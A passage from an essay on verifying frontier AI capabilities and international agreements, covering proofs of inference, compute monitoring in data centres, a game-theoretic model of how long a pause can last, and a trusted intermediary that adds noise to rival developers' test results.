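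Long tests could also be slow to prove. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving 1,000 answers one after another would take about four and a half days. The paper's own method produces proofs in milliseconds, but it relies on assumptions about how models behave instead of a full cryptographic guarantee.

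Such a proof also reveals more than an enclave does. In Liang and colleagues' method, the auditor has to know the model's architecture, which Anthropic withheld even from the METR staff who had wide access to its systems. The developer sees the test material after committing to a model, so the auditor needs new material for the next one. The proof covers a score on fixed texts, whereas many abilities that matter in a race appear only when a system works for hours with tools.

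### Watching the computers

None of these tests can rule out a better model elsewhere. But training one usually takes a lot of computing power, which is harder to hide than the model file. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) separates the problem of finding the chips from the problem of showing that known chips are not running a large training job, since an inspector could solve one without the other.

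The most detailed plan is *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They conclude that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states can already verify agreements to share knowledge about AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the chance that the recipient misuses that knowledge.

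In one version of the plan, monitoring devices in a data centre's network equipment record commitments to all the data that passes through, without revealing it. Later, the country under inspection supplies the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, run the agreed checks and release only the results. Satellite images and intelligence work would help find undeclared sites.

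Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread and be very hard for a rival to inspect. But they say the cost and difficulty of the network approach at large scale need more research.

Monitoring helps with completeness but reveals little about capability, because better methods can produce a stronger model from the same number of chips. Harack and colleagues assume that such progress may be rapid, and that developers may be able to spread training across many smaller sites. Records of computing use are also useful to a competitor, because a sudden increase in training suggests that a new model is coming. Verification research can also help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that some methods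 could uncover properties of a system that its own developers did not know about.

### Why verified restraint may not last

Even effective monitoring may support a pause for only a limited time. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries stop improving their AI systems, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, because much of its earlier progress came from the leader's discoveries, which help less as the gap closes. If it waited until month 12, greater computing power would cut that time to 8.6 months, and if it waited until month 24, to 5.7 months. The visible gap would be unchanged at month 24, but the leader would have less than half as long to discover cheating and respond.

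In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it resumes work and both get 1. Cheating does not pay as long as the chance of timely discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32%.

As the time available to discover cheating shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more intensively to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. But neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a pause. With Gan's assumed monitoring cost, the countries can no longer sustain the pause once a cheat could catch up in less than 6.9 months, which happens after month 18.9.

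| Case | Last month in which the countries can sustain a pause |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| Resuming work takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

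These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without evidence for their values. The model also assumes that every report of cheating is true. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to deter a country that weighs the payoffs as the model does, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. A government that wanted real security would need far better monitoring, which would make its pause unaffordable sooner.

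In the last row, a follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. That is too little time for the assumed monitoring to work, although monitoring at half the cost would be enough to start an agreement. In the model, the time for discovery would stop shrinking if the countries also froze their computing power, so a pause that covers both new chips and new models should be easier to verify over a long period.

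### An intermediary that adds noise

None of these methods alone provides the private signals of known accuracy that Chen's result requires. A trusted intermediary could produce such signals by testing each developer's best system, adding random errors to the results at an agreed rate, and sending the outcome only to the rival.

In the earlier case, a strong developer tests positive 78% of the time and a weak one always tests negative. The intermediary could produce a signal of accuracy 0.65 by reporting "high" after 74% of positive tests and 35% of negative ones. A weak developer's rival would then see "low" 65% of the time. A strong developer's rival would see "high" about 65% of the time, because 0.78 × 0.74 + 0.22 × 0.35 is about 0.65.

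A direct calculation shows that the intermediary can reach an accuracy of 0.65 with quite poor tests, as long as they detect a strong developer at least 46% of the time. Tests that miss half of all dangerous systems would be unacceptable to a regulator deciding whether a system is safe to release, but tests with that miss rate are good enough for the contest result to hold.

The intermediary needs to know how accurate its tests are and to test the developer's best system. If a strong developer hides its best model and submits a weak one, its rival sees "low" 65% of the time instead of 35%. In the two-firm example, this raises a strong firm's expected payoff from 0.56 to 0.86, compared with 0.71 if it secretly sent noise.

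A secure hardware enclave could reduce the need to trust the intermediary. Both developers could inspect the code that adds the errors, and the enclave could send each signal to its recipient without showing anyone the precise results. Trask and colleagues' procedure already lets the parties choose who receives a result, but their pilot did not involve two competitors or deliberately added errors.

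Another difficulty is that repeated signals can reveal too much. If the intermediary drew new errors every month while the developers' positions stayed the same, a rival could compare the signals. After nine months, the majority signal would be right 83% of the time, well above the accuracy that is best for the firms. The intermediary could instead repeat the same signal until a developer's position changed, but a new signal would then reveal that a position had changed.

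METR came closest to the role of Chen's intermediary in early 2026, when it held precise information about four rival companies at once. But that role would require METR to tell each company something about the others in private, and it took care to avoid even public comparisons.

### Capture, leaks and permission

An intermediary that relies on developers' goodwill may hesitate to upset them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it access to their models and free use of them. In its report on the four companies, METR acknowledges that the need for good relations influenced its work. It contested redactions only when they seemed important enough, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think central to its conclusions.

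Bias would be harder to spot in an intermediary that sends noisy signals, because everyone expects some of them to be wrong. The intermediary could favour one developer for years and blame the errors on chance. Publishing the code that adds the noise would limit this, but the intermediary could still favour a developer through its choice of tests.

One organisation would hold every competitor's secrets, so a leak would be dangerous. If a leak gave two rivals precise data about each other, they would lose everything they had gained from exchanging noisy signals. Harack points out that engineers can write software that keeps only the agreed result, but nobody can guarantee that a human inspector will forget what they saw. This favours automated tests over visiting experts, although experts are better at noticing when a test has failed to bring out an ability.

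The hardest problem is that developers decide what an intermediary may see. A law could compel them to give access, but current disclosure duties mostly serve governments and the public, and even an inspector with legal powers has to find out whether a developer has a better model that it hasn't disclosed. Computing records and interviews with staff can suggest that it does. Harack and colleagues say inspectors could arrange interviews comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement alone. Still, a company's engineers are the people most likely to know what it has left out.
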